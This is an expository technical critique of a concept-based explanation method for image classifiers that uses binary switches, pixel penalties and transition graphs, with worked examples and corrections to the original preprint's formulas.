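Each switch is on half of the time overall, so if the switches were independent, each pattern would have a probability of 0.25. Instead, $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ have a probability of 0.41 each, and the two mixed patterns have 0.09 each. If the encoder were more certain, with chances of 0.99 and 0.01, $p^*(1,1)$ would be 0.49.

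The estimate changes as the encoder learns. It shows which switches go together but not why. Tran and colleagues say they don't aim to learn the dependence between concepts, so they avoid the problem that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues expected to be hard.

For the six letters, an ideal set of switches would give each letter its own pattern:

| Bottom stroke | Right stroke | Middle stroke | Letter |
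|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | C |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | D |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | E |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | F |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | none |

If the letters are equally common, the bottom and middle strokes each appear in four of the six letters. If the strokes were independent, they would appear together in 44% of images, but only B and E have both, so they appear together in 33%. The strokes are therefore correlated, as Tran and colleagues claim, but in this set the correlation is negative. Their argument depends only on there being a correlation, not on its direction.

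A prior that set each switch on or off independently, with equal probability, would also give a quarter of the weight to the two patterns that match no letter. The training objective would then reward the classifier's outputs on images that nobody needs to explain. With $p^*$, these patterns have almost no weight once the encoder has learned the letters.

### The assumption behind the calculation

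With correlated switches, Tran and colleagues need a new proof that information flow equals mutual information. This is their Proposition 1:

$$I(\gamma \to Y) = I(\gamma;Y) = \mathbb{E}_{\gamma,Y}\left[\log\frac{p^*(\gamma)\,p(Y \mid \gamma)}{p^*(\gamma)\,p(Y)}\right]$$

The 2021 preprint leaves out the logarithm. Without it, the expression would equal 1 instead of 0 for switches that have no effect on $Y$.

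The proof reuses the result of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, with $c$ as all the switches and $n$ as all the variants, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. That result requires $c$ to be independent of $n$, but the variables inside $c$ may depend on each other. The switches can therefore be correlated, as long as the model draws the variants independently of them.

Real handwriting doesn't satisfy this assumption. The crossbar of an A has to reach across the letter, whereas the middle stroke of an E can be short, so the length of the middle stroke depends on whether there is a right stroke. If the model samples the length independently, some of its As will have a crossbar that stops halfway. The estimate $p^*$ allows for dependence between switches but not between switches and variants, although the same argument supports allowing for both.

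One could instead draw variants that the encoder has found in images with the same switches. This would avoid the odd As, but the result would no longer measure an intervention on the switches. Suppose letters with a bottom stroke are usually wider and the classifier relies only on width. The calculation would then attribute an effect of width to the bottom-stroke switch, just as an effect of orientation was attributed to colour in the bar images. Drawing the variants independently avoids this error, but it produces some letters that nobody would write.

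### Estimating the mutual information

At each training step, the calculation of Tran and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Encode a batch of images and compute $p^*(s)$ for each of the $2^M$ possible settings $s$ of the switches.
2. For each setting, draw $N_c$ sets of variants from their priors. Decode an image from each set and give it to the classifier.
3. Average the class probabilities over these $N_c$ images to get $p(y \mid s)$.
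4. Average $p(y \mid s)$ over the settings, weighted by $p^*(s)$, to get $p(y)$.
5. Subtract the weighted average entropy of $p(y \mid s)$ from the entropy of $p(y)$.

The gradient of the result passes back through the classifier to the decoder. The classifier's learned values stay the same, but it has to supply gradients as well as probabilities, so a web service that returns only a class name wouldn't be enough. Because the decoder is trained through the classifier, it may also learn changes that affect this particular classifier's output without resembling a part.

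This calculation does not test whether the encoder's switch settings describe the real image. The encoder could give every switch a 0.5 chance of being on for every image, which would make $p^*$ uniform. The mutual information could still be high if the decoder drew a different letter for each setting. The reconstruction error prevents this outcome, because a randomly chosen letter would seldom match the original image.

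The pseudocode in the 2021 preprint doesn't match steps 3 to 5. It computes the average $p(y \mid s)$ but never uses it. The lines for the entropy and for $p(y)$ instead use the classifier's output for a single decoded image. The preprint's formula for $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ correctly contains $p(y \mid s)$, as does the corresponding pseudocode of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues.

The difference is large enough to matter. For example, the only switch might do nothing and be on half of the time, while the variants alone decide whether the image is an E or an F, with equal chances. The correct mutual information is 0, since both settings give E half of the time. The printed version compares one image from each setting. Half of the time these are different letters, which yields 1 bit, and otherwise they are the same letter, which yields 0, so the average is 0.5 bits. In general, the printed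 version overestimates the mutual information on average, because it counts some of the variants' effect as an effect of the switches.

This is probably a mistake in the written algorithm, not in the program. The pseudocode also gives the list of class probabilities a length of $K$, the number of values in each $\alpha_i$, but the list needs one entry per class. Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the formula.

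The preprint doesn't give a value for $N_c$ either. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used 100 values of the causal factors and 25 of the others for their 3s and 8s, so each training step decoded 2,500 images. With 25 draws per setting, the eight settings of three switches would need only $8 \times 25 = 200$ images. A small $N_c$ also inflates the estimate, but for the useless switch above, 25 draws would reduce the error from 0.5 bits to about 0.01.

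With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings. At 25 draws each, going through all of them would mean decoding over 26 million images at every training step, so this is practical only for a small number of switches. A program could instead draw settings at random from $p^*$, or calculate only the settings that have any weight in $p^*$. Tran and colleagues train on batches of 265 images, so if the encoder is certain about every switch, at most 265 settings have any weight, however many switches there are.

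### When high mutual information and flips disagree

A binary concept explanation depends on what happens when one switch flips. The mutual information is a score for all the switches together, weighted by how often each on/off pattern occurs. Two invented examples show how much this score can differ from the effect of a single flip.

Imagine pictures of four lamps on one circuit. All four are lit in half of the pictures and dark in the other half, and each lamp has a switch in the model. The classifier returns "yes" if exactly two lamps are lit. With an independent prior that gives every switch equal chances, 6 of the 16 settings have two lamps lit. The probability of "yes" is 0.375, and since the setting determines the answer, the mutual information equals the entropy:

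$$-0.375\log_2 0.375 - 0.625\log_2 0.625 \approx 0.954 \text{ bits}$$

This is close to the maximum of 1 bit for two classes, but no single flip changes the answer, because flipping one lamp in a real picture leaves one or three lit. Under $p^*$, only the settings with all lamps lit or all dark have any weight, so the answer is always "no" and the mutual information is 0, consistent with single flips having no effect. Tran and colleagues designed $p^*$ for this kind of failure, and report that some of their runs with the independent prior had high mutual information even though setting the switches seldom changed the class.

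Now suppose half the portraits show people with both eyes open and half show people with both eyes closed. Each eye has a switch, and the classifier returns "winking" if exactly one eye is open (an exclusive or). Under $p^*$, the two winking patterns have probability 0, so the answer is always "not winking" and the mutual information is 0 bits. But flipping either switch in any portrait changes the answer to "winking". Under the independent prior, the mutual information is 1 bit, which is consistent with the effect of the flips.

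Both values are zero when the encoder gives every switch a probability of exactly 0 or 1. If it gave each switch a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, as in the earlier example, $p^*$ would give 0.28 bits for the lamps and 0.68 for the eyes.

"It is not winking because both eyes are open" is a good explanation, and flipping a switch would confirm it, but training with $p^*$ would give the model no reward for finding the switches for the eyes. One can still defend the zero for the eyes, because a face with one eye open doesn't occur in this dataset, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues require combinations that occur naturally. The classifier also gives the same answer for every portrait, so the switches have no variation to explain.

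The version of information flow that fixes other variables gives the right result in both examples. To measure the flow from one lamp, we fix the other three as they are in a picture and set that lamp to lit or dark with equal probability. The answer never changes, so the flow is 0 bits. When we fix one eye and vary the other in the same way, the answer changes every time, so the flow is 1 bit. This assumes that setting some switches from outside doesn't affect the others, which is reasonable if they are correlated only because they share a cause, such as the circuit.

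It would also take less computation when there are many switches, because each image needs only one extra decoding per switch. Tran and colleagues already decode these flipped images for their pixel penalties. But they have a reason to prefer a joint score, which rewards switches that separate more classes. If all three switches only turned an E into an F and back, each would look effective on its own, but their joint mutual information would be at most 1 bit. Distinguishing all six letters would give $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits.

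The joint score also works better in the experiments of Tran and colleagues than the example of the eyes suggests, because the experiments use so few switches. The four digits have four patterns, so if the mutual information reaches its maximum of 2 bits, each pattern produces a different digit and every flip changes the class. In the table of letters, each of the six patterns in use allows three flips. Of these 18 flips, 14 lead to another letter's pattern and must change the class if the mutual information is at its maximum. The other four lead to an unused pattern and may leave the class unchanged even then.

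This depends on keeping the number of possible patterns close to the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, 20 switches and one pattern per class, fewer than one in 1,000 possible patterns would be used. Most flips could then lead to patterns that have no weight in $p^*$, and high mutual information would be little evidence that those flips change the class.

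## Pixel rules that keep each switch to a readable part

Tran and colleagues trained their model on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 with only the VAE loss and the reward for mutual information, and found a switch that replaced a 4, 7 or 9 with a 1. The class changed, but the pictures didn't show what makes an image a 1. They then added two rules that limit how flipping a switch may change the pixels. With these rules, the model learned that a top stroke separates a 7 from a 1.

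The other terms in the loss can't prevent such replacements, because very different sets of switches can score equally well on them. In the ideal set of switches for the letters, an E has a bottom stroke and no right stroke, an A has a right stroke and no bottom stroke, and both have a middle stroke. We could replace the switches for the bottom and right strokes with $s$, which is 1 if there is a bottom stroke, and $t$, which is 1 if exactly one of the two strokes is present. Together, $s$ and $t$ determine both strokes, so the mutual information stays the same. But flipping $s$ in an E removes the bottom stroke, and because $t$ is still 1, a right stroke appears and the E becomes an A.

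The reconstructions could be just as good, although $\beta$ would have to store the shape of the right stroke in a B or D, where $t$ is 0. So we need another reason to prefer switches for single strokes. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved more generally that unsupervised learning can't reliably separate the factors behind a set of images without built-in assumptions about the model and the data. The pixel rules are assumptions of this kind.

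### The two penalties

Both rules compare two decoded images for each switch $i$. In $\hat{x}^{1}$ the switch is on, in $\hat{x}^{0}$ it is off, and all the other latent values are the same. For images with $P$ pixels, the penalties are:

$$r_{\mathrm{compact}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\big|\hat{x}^{1}_p - \hat{x}^{0}_p\big|, \qquad r_{\mathrm{direction}} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\max\big(0,\ \hat{x}^{0}_p - \hat{x}^{1}_p\big)$$

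Compactness penalizes every change in brightness. Direction penalizes only pixels that are brighter with the switch off, which means that they brighten when the part disappears or darken when it appears. Here is an example with four pixels:

| Pixel | Switch on | Switch off | Compactness | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
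| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | | | 0.25 | 0.075 |

Pixel 2 changes as it should if it is part of a stroke that the switch removes. Pixel 4 gets brighter when the switch is turned off, so turning it off also adds something new to the image.

If "on" and "off" swapped meanings, compactness would still be 0.25, but direction would rise to $0.7/4 = 0.175$. The direction rule therefore also determines which state counts as "present". Without it, a switch could be 1 for letters that lack a middle stroke, and an explanation that treated 1 as "present" would wrongly describe those letters as having the stroke.

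The preprint doesn't specify which norm it uses for compactness, and the formula above assumes absolute differences. With squared differences, the penalty in the example would be 0.145. The choice affects what the model learns, because a change of 0.01 counts as 0.01 in absolute terms but only 0.0001 when squared. Under a squared penalty, a switch could therefore alter the whole image slightly and still be penalized very little. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian $L_1$ Regularization* (2021) applies an absolute penalty to the pixel changes caused by small movements of continuous latent variables, also to limit each variable to a few pixels.

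Despite its name, the compactness rule penalizes changing forty scattered pixels as much as changing forty in a line. When a switch produces a connected stroke, it's because the decoder also has to reconstruct real letters.

### How strongly the rules apply

For the letters, the weight is 50 for compactness and 1,000 for direction. In the four-pixel example, these weights give a total penalty of $50 \times 0.25 + 1000 \times 0.075 = 87.5$. If pixel 4 had stayed at 0, the total would be 8.75, so brightening that one pixel by 0.3 accounts for 90% of the penalty.

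As a rough calculation, suppose one stroke of a letter covers 40 of the 1,024 pixels, each with a brightness of 0.9. Removing it gives a compactness penalty of about 0.035 and a direction penalty of 0, for a weighted total of 1.8. If a switch instead replaces an E with an A, so that 80 such pixels go dark and 80 others light up, compactness adds 7.0 to the weighted total and direction adds 70.3. The total penalty is then about 44 times as large as for removing the stroke, whereas with compactness alone it would be only four times as large. At these weights, the direction rule therefore contributes most to preventing replacements.

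The easiest way to satisfy both rules is a switch that changes nothing, which makes both penalties zero. Only the reward for mutual information and, to some extent, the reconstruction error discourage this. Together, the terms favour the smallest change in one direction that still moves the image to another class.

For the digits, Tran and colleagues increase the compactness weight gradually, perhaps because a heavy penalty from the start could suppress a switch before it has found a useful part. The weight starts at 5 and rises by 5 every 100 training steps until it reaches 100, after 1,900 steps. The direction weight is 1,000. For the clothing, the preprint gives the compactness weight as "10e", evidently a misprint, so anyone repeating that experiment has to find a suitable value.

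### How good the evidence for the rules is

The comparison on the digits supports the rules, but it mainly compares pictures. The total transition effect can't show whether a switch controls a readable part, because a switch that turns every 4, 7 and 9 into a 1 would score well on it. Tran and colleagues judged readability by looking at the concepts and did not report a test with other people.

Tran and colleagues also removed both rules at once by setting $\lambda_R$ to 0 instead of 1. This shows that at least one of the rules helps, but not how much each contributes. The calculation above suggests that training with only the direction rule might prevent most replacements, which would be easy to test. They also report that the rules made the concepts more consistent between training runs.

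### What the direction rule assumes about images

The direction rule works for handwriting because a stroke adds brightness to a black background, which has a value of zero. The stroke also hides nothing behind it, so if the decoder removes it, the correct replacement is always black.

Reversing the meaning of the switch is enough to handle some images that break these assumptions. For example, a classifier might separate white rings from white discs. The natural concept is the hole, but adding a hole darkens pixels, so the rule penalizes it. The model can avoid the penalty with a switch that is on when the centre is filled. The explanation is then "it is a ring because it lacks a filled centre", which is correct but slightly awkward. However, the switch is off for every ring, so $\psi_i$ is zero and the concept-specific variant can't record the size of the hole. That information has to go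 into $\beta$, mixed with properties of the whole image.

Black print on white paper has the same problem for every part. Swapping $\hat{x}^{1}$ and $\hat{x}^{0}$ in the direction formula requires a present part to darken pixels instead. This works if the whole dataset has dark objects on a light background, but not if some images have light objects on a dark background.

Other features incur the direction penalty whichever state counts as "on". If a 40-pixel stroke moves to an empty part of the image, 40 pixels darken and 40 brighten, and the penalty is about 35 with the weights for the letters. The model could use one switch for a stroke in the upper position and another for a stroke in the lower position, but then moving the stroke takes two flips, and flipping only one produces an image with both strokes or neither.

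Changing a colour causes a similar problem. A colour image usually stores three brightness values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Turning a pixel from pure red, $(1, 0, 0)$, to pure green, $(0, 1, 0)$, lowers one value and raises another by the same amount. If the rule treats each value as a pixel, the direction penalty is $1/3$ in both directions.

Even a zebra's stripes would violate the rule. Adding stripes of brightness 0.1 and 0.9 to a grey horse of brightness 0.5 darkens some pixels by 0.4 and brightens others by 0.4. If the dark and light stripes cover equal areas, half of the total change is in the wrong direction, whichever direction counts as "on".

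### Objects in front of a scene

Photographs add another difficulty because one object can hide another. Suppose a bird has a brightness of 0.5, the sky 0.8 and dark water 0.2. Adding the bird in front of the sky darkens the pixels by 0.3, while adding it in front of the water brightens them by 0.3. The direction rule would penalize the same part in one photograph and accept it in the other. To remove the bird, the decoder also has to draw an estimate of the sky or water hidden behind it.

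In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) studied additive decoders, which build an image by adding up one image per object. Images of bright strokes on black are close to additive, except where strokes overlap. If every part only adds brightness, the direction penalty is always zero. But Lachapelle and colleagues explain that an additive decoder can't represent one object hiding another, because the object in front, such as the bird, would have to change a pixel by the same amount whatever was behind it.

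Models that learn to separate objects commonly use masks instead. At each pixel, every object has a share between 0 and 1, and the shares add up to 1. If the bird has brightness 0.5 and a share of 0.99, and the sky has brightness 0.8 and a share of 0.01, the pixel's brightness is $0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.503$. Without the bird, the sky's share becomes 1 and the pixel's brightness becomes 0.8. With masks, an object that is present takes over pixels, which may make them brighter or darker.

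Addition has an advantage for flips, though, which often need combinations that never occurred in training. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an additive decoder can draw such combinations. For example, it can draw two balls that are both high up after training on images where each was high up, but never both at once. In their simulations, a non-additive decoder failed at this. But the proof doesn't apply directly to switches, because it excludes discrete latent variables. Tran and colleagues' decoder is also an ordinary network, and the direction rule only encourages it to behave as if it added parts together.

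Tran and colleagues describe compactness as a rule that suits many tasks, and direction as specific to grayscale images. All three of their datasets show light shapes on a black background. They leave other domains, including medical images, text and tables, to future work, and expect readable concepts to be harder to obtain in more complicated ones. Methods for colour images need another way to define what it means for a part to be present.

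### Whose preferences decide what counts as a part

Tran and colleagues present the rules as examples of a more flexible approach, in which a user can supply any function that takes the two images $\hat{x}^{1}$ and $\hat{x}^{0}$ and scores how useful the concept is. Training then searches for switches that score well on this function and affect the classifier.

The proof by Locatello and colleagues implies that some preference is unavoidable. They recommend that researchers state such assumptions explicitly. A formula does this well because a reader can see that a penalty discourages large changes and can object to it. But the choice of formula also affects which explanations the model can find.

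A classifier might recognise water birds by the water behind them. If changing the background alters 700 of 1,024 pixels by 0.3 each, half of them in the wrong direction, the penalty is about 113 with the weights used for the letters, compared with 1.8 for removing a stroke. If the classifier also relied slightly on the bird's beak, training could well produce a switch for the beak and none for the water. The explanation would then be true but would leave out the main reason for the classification.

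Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) use a different rule in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, looking for concepts that affect separate groups of pixels, whether by brightening or darkening them. They prove that their method recovers the original factors, even correlated ones, if the images were really generated this way and the encoder meets certain conditions. The proof is for continuous factors, so it gives some support for learning on-off switches for separate strokes, but no guarantee.

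They tested it on artificial images of four bars, three of which changed from black to white while the fourth moved up and down. The method recovered all four factors perfectly. As they had predicted, it failed on images of a single bar that varied in colour, width and position, because these factors affect the same pixels. A weaker rule succeeded on these images by allowing two factors to change the same pixels as long as the products of their changes add up to zero. For example, moving a bar upwards brightens its top edge and darkens its bottom edge, while thickening it brightens both, so the products cancel.

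The absolute penalty on continuous variables has a similar limit. *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian $L_1$ Regularization* notes that the penalty may not help when the main factors all affect one object in the same patch of the image. Compactness can't separate such factors either, because switches for the bar's colour and width may each change only a few pixels.

Leemann and colleagues also tried more realistic conditions, using encoders that had to learn from the data and images of coloured 3D shapes that only roughly satisfied their assumptions. Their rule for separate pixels still gave the best results in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the highest score was 0.748, where 1 means that each concept matches exactly one true factor. So even a rule with a proof only partly separates the concepts when its assumptions hold approximately.

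A user's expectations about the task can cause a more serious omission. Suppose a radiologist adds a rule that a flip may change only pixels inside the lungs, because that is where the disease would be. If the classifier relies on a hospital's mark in the corner of the X-ray, no switch that obeys the rule can reveal this. She might still get a readable concept with a small effect on the output, which would seem to confirm what she already believed.

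The rules are less of a problem for the concepts that training finds than for those it misses. A preference for strokes doesn't by itself make a classifier respond to a stroke, and flipping the switch still tests whether it does. But the absence of the water or the corner mark from the list of concepts is little evidence that the classifier ignores it. One could retrain the model with a weaker compactness penalty, or without the restriction to the lungs, and see what the new switches change.

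## Reading an explanation: flips, transition graphs and reported results

After training, the switches work but have no names, and nobody knows yet which classes they separate. The user finds out by flipping them. For one image, the procedure of Tran and colleagues is as follows:

1. Encode the image to get its switches $\gamma$, concept-specific variants $\alpha$ and global variants $\beta$.
2. Decode these values to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
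3. Give $\hat{x}$ to the classifier and note the class.
4. Flip one switch and leave every other value as it is.
5. Decode again.
6. Give the new image to the classifier and note the class.
7. Subtract one decoded image from the other to see what appeared or disappeared.

The comparison starts from the reconstruction because the decoder never redraws an image perfectly. If we compared the flipped image with the original, any blur from the decoder would look like an effect of the flip. The explanation therefore applies to the reconstruction rather than the original. If the classifier returns E for the original and F for the reconstruction, the flips explain the F, which isn't how it classified the original. It's easy to compare the two classes at step 3 and set such images aside, but the preprint doesn't report how many there were.

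Another small problem is that the switches are still set at random during testing. A switch with a probability of 0.6 turns on in only 60% of attempts, so the same image could get two different explanations. Using the more likely value of each switch and the centre of each continuous variable's distribution would avoid this.

A reader needs more than one image to name a switch. For each switch, the preprint shows a row of different letters, with the reconstructions, flipped versions and differences lined up below one another. If the difference in every column is a bar at the bottom, "bottom stroke" is a reasonable name.

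The explanation then lists only the switches whose flip changes the class, with the new class in brackets.

Some brackets are less informative than others. An F lacks a bottom stroke (otherwise E) and lacks a right stroke (otherwise A). Removing its middle stroke leaves a shape like the Greek capital gamma, which is none of the six letters. The classifier has no "none of these" output, so it must assign the shape to one of the six. If it outputs C, then "it has a middle stroke (otherwise it would be a C)" is true of the classifier, even though people wouldn't call that shape a C.

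### What should leave the class unchanged

The continuous variables capture differences that shouldn't matter to the classifier. To see what a concept-specific variant does, Tran and colleagues turn its switch on, since $\alpha_i$ has no effect with the switch off, then change $\alpha_i$ in steps and decode each value. They vary $\beta$ in the same way, but without setting a switch. For the letters, the variants of the bottom and middle strokes changed the strokes' length, and the variant of the right stroke changed its shape.

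Training encourages this division indirectly. The mutual information $H(Y) - H(Y \mid \gamma)$ is highest when the switches alone determine the class, whatever the variants are.

But length must matter at some values. If the bottom stroke of an E is short enough, most people will read an F. The smallest possible $\alpha_i$ is 0.5, and if the decoder draws only a stub at that value, the class could change with the switch still on. A careful user would vary $\alpha_i$ from 0.5 to about 2.5, which covers 95% of the prior, and classify each resulting image.

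Tran and colleagues say the global variants have a small effect on the classifier, but they give no number. One could measure the effect by redrawing every image with, say, 20 random values of a variant and counting how often the predicted class changes.

### From flips to a transition graph

Flips explain one image at a time. To summarise them, Tran and colleagues collect all images whose reconstruction the classifier assigns to class $u$, a set they call $X_u$, and set one switch to the same value $d$ in all of them. The transition probability is the share that the classifier then assigns to class $v$:

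$$w_{u,v}^{do(\gamma_i=d)} = \frac{1}{|X_u|}\sum_{x \in X_u}\mathbb{1}\big[f(\hat{x}^{\,do(\gamma_i=d)}) = v\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Here are invented results for the middle stroke, with 100 images read as E and 100 read as C:

| Class before | Middle stroke set to | Becomes C | Becomes E | Becomes F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
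| E | off | 85 | 10 | 5 |
| E | on | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | off | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C | on | 88 | 12 | 0 |

In this run, removing the stroke usually changes the classification from E to C (probability 0.85), but adding it rarely changes C to E (0.12). An average over the two directions would hide this difference.

In the graph, each class is a node and each transition is an arrow. The arrow is solid if the switch was turned on and dashed if it was turned off, and a thicker arrow means a higher probability. Tran and colleagues leave out transitions with a probability below 0.1. The table would therefore produce a thick dashed arrow from E to C, a thin solid arrow from C to E, and no arrow from E to F, which has a probability of 0.05.

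With 100 images, that omission is partly luck, because five cases out of 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 11%. Another sample could have produced an arrow. The cut-off can also hide a large effect if the reclassified images are spread across several classes. For example, if turning off a switch reclassified 9% of the Es as each of the other five letters, 45% of the Es would change class, but the graph would have no arrow from E.

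Setting a switch to off flips it only if it was on. If the encoder found no middle stroke in 6 of the 100 Es, turning the stroke off can't change those 6, so only 4 of the 10 unchanged images had a stroke removed without effect. Among the 94 images with a stroke, the share that became C is $85/94 \approx 0.90$. The transition probability of 0.85 combines how often the encoder finds the stroke with what happens when the decoder removes it.

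It also counts only the classifier's verdicts, so it misses a flip that makes E less likely without changing the verdict.

For the letters, we can work out what the graphs should look like from the ideal set of strokes:

| Switch | Pairs of letters it should connect |
|---|---|
| Bottom stroke | A and B, E and F |
| Right stroke | A and F, B and E, C and D |
| Middle stroke | B and D, C and E |

Tran and colleagues found exactly the table's pairs for the bottom stroke in their graph. Arrows outside the table aren't necessarily errors, because four flips, such as removing the middle stroke of an F, produce shapes that match no letter.

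### The total transition effect

To compare whole sets of switches, Tran and colleagues combine the transition probabilities into one score, the total transition effect (TTE). With $M$ switches and $T$ classes, the preprint defines it as

$$\mathrm{TTE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \sum_{u,v=1}^{T}\Big[w_{u,v}^{do(\gamma_i=1)} + w_{u,v}^{do(\gamma_i=0)}\Big]$$

As printed, this formula gives the same result for every set of switches. The sum runs over all pairs of classes, including $u = v$, which stands for images that keep their class. The classifier assigns every image to exactly one class, so the probabilities for a given $u$ and $d$ add up to 1:

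$$\sum_{v=1}^{T} w_{u,v}^{do(\gamma_i=d)} = 1$$

Each switch has $T$ classes and two settings, so its total is $2T$. The average over $M$ switches is also $2T$, which is 12 for the six letters, 8 for the four digits and 6 for the three kinds of clothing. In the example above, the four rows add up to 4, and they would still do so if the switch did nothing and all 100 images in every row kept their class. The total differs only if a class has no images, which leaves its transition probabilities undefined.

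Tran and colleagues print the same formula in their workshop version. Their program must have calculated something else, though, because they report runs with a small TTE and runs with a large one. The obvious correction is to leave out the pairs with $u = v$:

$$\mathrm{TTE}_{\mathrm{changed}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \sum_{u \neq v}\Big[w_{u,v}^{do(\gamma_i=1)} + w_{u,v}^{do(\gamma_i=0)}\Big]$$

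In this version, turning a switch on or off can change an image's class only if the switch was in the opposite position. For each class, the two settings together therefore give the share of images that change class when we flip the switch. The score adds up these shares over the classes and averages them over the switches, so it lies between 0 and $T$. Dividing it by $T$ gives the average share of flips that change the class, with every class counting equally.

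With the ideal strokes, 14 of the 18 flips turn one letter into another. If the other four leave the class unchanged, the corrected score is $14/3 \approx 4.67$ out of 6, and 78% of flips succeed.

A higher score isn't always better. A decoder could draw a right stroke whenever an odd number of the three switches is on, and store everything else about the letter in $\beta$. Flipping any switch would then add or remove the right stroke, which would change all six letters and give a perfect score of 6. But all three switches would control the same part, so no explanation of an E could mention its middle stroke. Mutual information would reveal this problem, because it would be at most 1 bit instead of 2.58.

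The TTE also doesn't depend on which classes the images move to. A switch that turns 90% of Es into Cs contributes as much as one that turns 18% of Es into each of the other five letters, although only the first lets us write "otherwise it would be a C". Tran and colleagues want each switch to move a class to just one other class, so it would make sense to also report the largest transition probability for each class.

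They prefer the TTE to information flow because it measures the effect on the user's own images more directly. The corrected TTE does deserve this preference, because it keeps the variants of each real image, while information flow draws variants at random. They also say that the TTE is easier for end users to understand, and "78% of flips change the class" is easier to grasp than a number of bits.

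### The switches for letters, digits and clothing

Tran and colleagues trained a small convolutional network for each task and then explained it. The version they describe in detail has 330,920 learned values, and the generative model used to explain it has 1,394,726, more than four times as many. They trained the classifiers for 20 passes through the data and the generative models for 30. In the preprint, they report only one test accuracy, 95.45%, and don't say which dataset it is for.

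The figures label the switches and some of the global variants:

| Dataset | Switches | Global variants shown |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, letters A–F | bottom stroke, middle stroke, right stroke | width, slant |
| MNIST, digits 1, 4, 7, 9 | middle stroke, top stroke | cross, roundness, width |
| Fashion-MNIST, t-shirt/top, dress, coat | long sleeve, shoulder + body shape | lower width, darkness, neck height |

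The original paper numbers the letter switches inconsistently. In the text, switch 1 is the right stroke and switch 2 is the middle stroke, while the captions reverse the two. This doesn't affect the results, but it can make the graphs confusing.

The letters are the most convincing case, because each switch controls one part that anyone can name. The digit switches are also easy to interpret. Plausibly, one controls a top stroke and the other a middle stroke. A 1 would then have neither, a 7 only the top one, a 4 only the middle one and a 9 both. Each of the four patterns would be a digit, so every flip would turn one digit into another.

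One of the global variants for the digits is labeled "cross", presumably for the short bar that some people draw through a 7. The model stores this bar in a continuous variable, even though the bar is either present or absent. Training should produce this result, since a 7 remains a 7 with or without the bar. The switches therefore cover only the on/off parts that change the class, and with two switches, none were left for other parts.

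The clothing explanations are harder to read. "Long sleeve" is a clear part, and a coat has long sleeves while a t-shirt usually doesn't. But "shoulder + body shape" names two features that change together. When flipping this switch changes the class, we can't tell whether the classifier responded to the shoulders, the outline of the body or the combination. Every garment also has a body shape, so "it is a dress because it lacks shoulder and body shape" isn't a useful explanation. A user could say that the switch selects between two outlines, but the explanation was meant to describe parts as present or absent.

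The preprint reports this result only in its appendix and doesn't discuss it. The result matters because the clothing dataset is the closest of the three to ordinary photographs, though its images are still small, grayscale and on a black background.

### The ten-run comparison

The main quantitative experiment concerns $p^*(\gamma)$, the estimate of how often each pattern of switches occurs in the data. Tran and colleagues trained the model ten times with mutual information based on $p^*$, ten times with mutual information based on the VAE's prior, and ten times without any reward for mutual information. They did this for all three datasets, kept the pixel rules in every run, and plotted the mutual information and the TTE.

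The runs without the reward found no switches that change the class. Some runs with the VAE's prior had high mutual information but a small TTE. The two scores agreed better in runs with $p^*$.

Tran and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the difference between the prior and the real frequencies of the patterns. The lamp example, in which the classifier responds only to combinations that never occur, shows that such a difference can cause a mismatch. But it can't fully explain the mismatch for the digits if the mutual information was close to its maximum of 2 bits, because every flip should then change the class, however often the patterns occur. A flip could then fail only if the variants of real images differ from the randomly drawn variants used to calculate the mutual information. For example, $\beta$ might store so much about a real 4 that the decoder keeps drawing a 4 after the flip.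 Using $p^*$ wouldn't directly fix this, because that calculation also draws the variants at random.

The comparison also seems to change two things, since the choice between $p^*$ and the prior affects both how the model trains and how its mutual information is calculated. Better agreement could mean that training with $p^*$ produces better switches, or just that calculating with $p^*$ measures the same switches more accurately. Calculating both versions of the mutual information for every trained model would separate these explanations. Comparing only the TTE would show whether the switches improved, but the text gives no averages for it, so readers have to judge from the plots. The mutual information was measured at test time according to the text, but at training time according to the caption.

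### Comparison with continuous factors

For the letters, Tran and colleagues also trained a model with the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, which uses continuous causal factors instead of switches. They gave it ten factors and encouraged three of them to affect the classifier. These are sensible choices because their own model has three switches and passes ten values to its decoder.

They then raised or lowered the factor with the largest causal effect in each image until the classifier's answer changed. Lowering it turned one D into a B by adding a middle stroke but turned another D into a C, so there is no single way to complete "otherwise it would be a ...". Raising it in an A or B affected the middle stroke but also changed the shape of the right stroke, which mixes a difference that matters to the classifier with one that shouldn't.

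These pictures support the claim that the complete method of Tran and colleagues gives more readable parts, but they don't show that the switches are the reason. Tran and colleagues' model also had the pixel rules, and the description of the continuous model includes none. Without those rules, its switches could replace a whole digit, so the rules may account for much of the difference. A fairer test would be to train the continuous model with a compactness penalty, or to remove the rules from both models.

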